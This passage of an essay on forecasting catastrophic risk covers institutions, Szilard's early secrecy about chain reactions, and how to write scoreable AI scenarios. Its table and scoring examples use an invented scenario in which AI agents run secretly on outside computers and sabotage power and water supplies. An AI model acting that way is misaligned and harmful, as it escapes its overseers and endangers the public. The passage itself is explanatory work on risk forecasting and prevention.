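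In Marketplace's *Nobel winner Mokyr on innovation, AI and humans messing things up* (2025), Mokyr also warned that if institutions fail to improve along with technology, people likely to abuse their power will get more of it. Bocconi University's *Is Technology Our Enemy* adds that global side effects are likely to cost far more to fix, and that some opponents adapt to every fix, as bacteria do to drugs and criminals to security software.

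The many small AI failures so far give institutions something to learn from, which nobody had with atmospheric ignition. It is less clear whether institutions are learning fast enough. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in 2026 that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the argument support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Resilience requires the same kind of ordinary government work, so their optimism depends on governments doing it better than they have.

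### Szilard and early action

Someone who doubts that institutions will learn in time has to act before the evidence is complete. Szilard did this with the atomic bomb, long before he warned about cobalt bombs. In a September 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off more. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

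Leo Szilard did not know which element would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and physicists turned to uranium only after fission was discovered at the end of 1938. In 1939 he asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing research that could help Germany build a bomb. A team in Paris published anyway, but by 1940 American physicists were holding papers back. One of the withheld papers contained measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

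Szilard was right about the kind of danger years before he knew which element would produce it, and secrecy was useful whichever element that turned out to be. Measures against beryllium alone would have achieved nothing. His case shows that early action can work, but we can't tell from it how often, because the story is famous for his having been right and nobody has counted the scientists who kept harmless ideas secret and slowed useful research.

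### Writing or judging an AI scenario

Many of the difficulties in scoring old warnings came from missing details that their authors could have supplied. A writer of an AI scenario can avoid most of them by taking the steps in this table, which uses invented figures:

| Step | Hard to check | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Date it | "Soon" | Before 1 January 2036 |
| Give a probability | "Could" | 4% |
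| State the kind of harm | "Disaster" | AI causes at least ten million deaths within a year |
| State the route separately | Left inside the story | AI agents spread to outside computers and sabotage power and water supplies (2.5%) |
| Reserve probability for other causes | Nothing | Any other route, including ones nobody has described (1.5%) |
| State what prevention would change | "We must act" | 2% if data centres can isolate any agent within minutes, 4% if they can't |

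A single date can still mislead. *AI 2027* was named for the year its authors thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032, and they had to add a note after readers took 2027 as a firm prediction. A writer should therefore give both the most likely year and the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

Stating the harm separately from how it comes about lets readers give a scenario partial credit. If AI helped somebody cause ten million deaths with an engineered disease, the scenario in the table would be right about the kind of harm but wrong about sabotage as the cause. Readers can also check for the conjunction fallacy, which here would mean rating the detailed story as more likely than the harm happening by any route.

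A common way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by 2036 a 4% chance and another gives it 40%, they score 0.0016 and 0.16 if it doesn't happen, and about 0.92 and 0.36 if it does. One outcome is weak evidence about who was the better forecaster, and scores calculated after a catastrophe would come too late to be useful.

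Writers can get earlier evidence by adding a date and probability for each step along the route. Suppose a writer estimates a 25% chance that by 2028 an agent will run for a week on outside computers without their owners' knowledge, and a 10% chance that the rest of this scenario follows if it does. Multiplying the two gives the 2.5% in the table. If the first step happens, the estimate for that route should rise to 10%. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the estimate should fall, but not to zero, because the step could still happen later.

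The last step in the table, stating the effect of prevention, addresses the problem that made the CFC forecasts hard to score. If data centres install the controls and nothing happens, the 2% forecast is the one to judge. The forecaster can't credit the controls if nothing happens without them. This step also exposes conflicts between measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Openly available models would have the opposite effects. They expect other measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, to help in either case, so a government can adopt those before anyone has settled which reference class AI belongs to.
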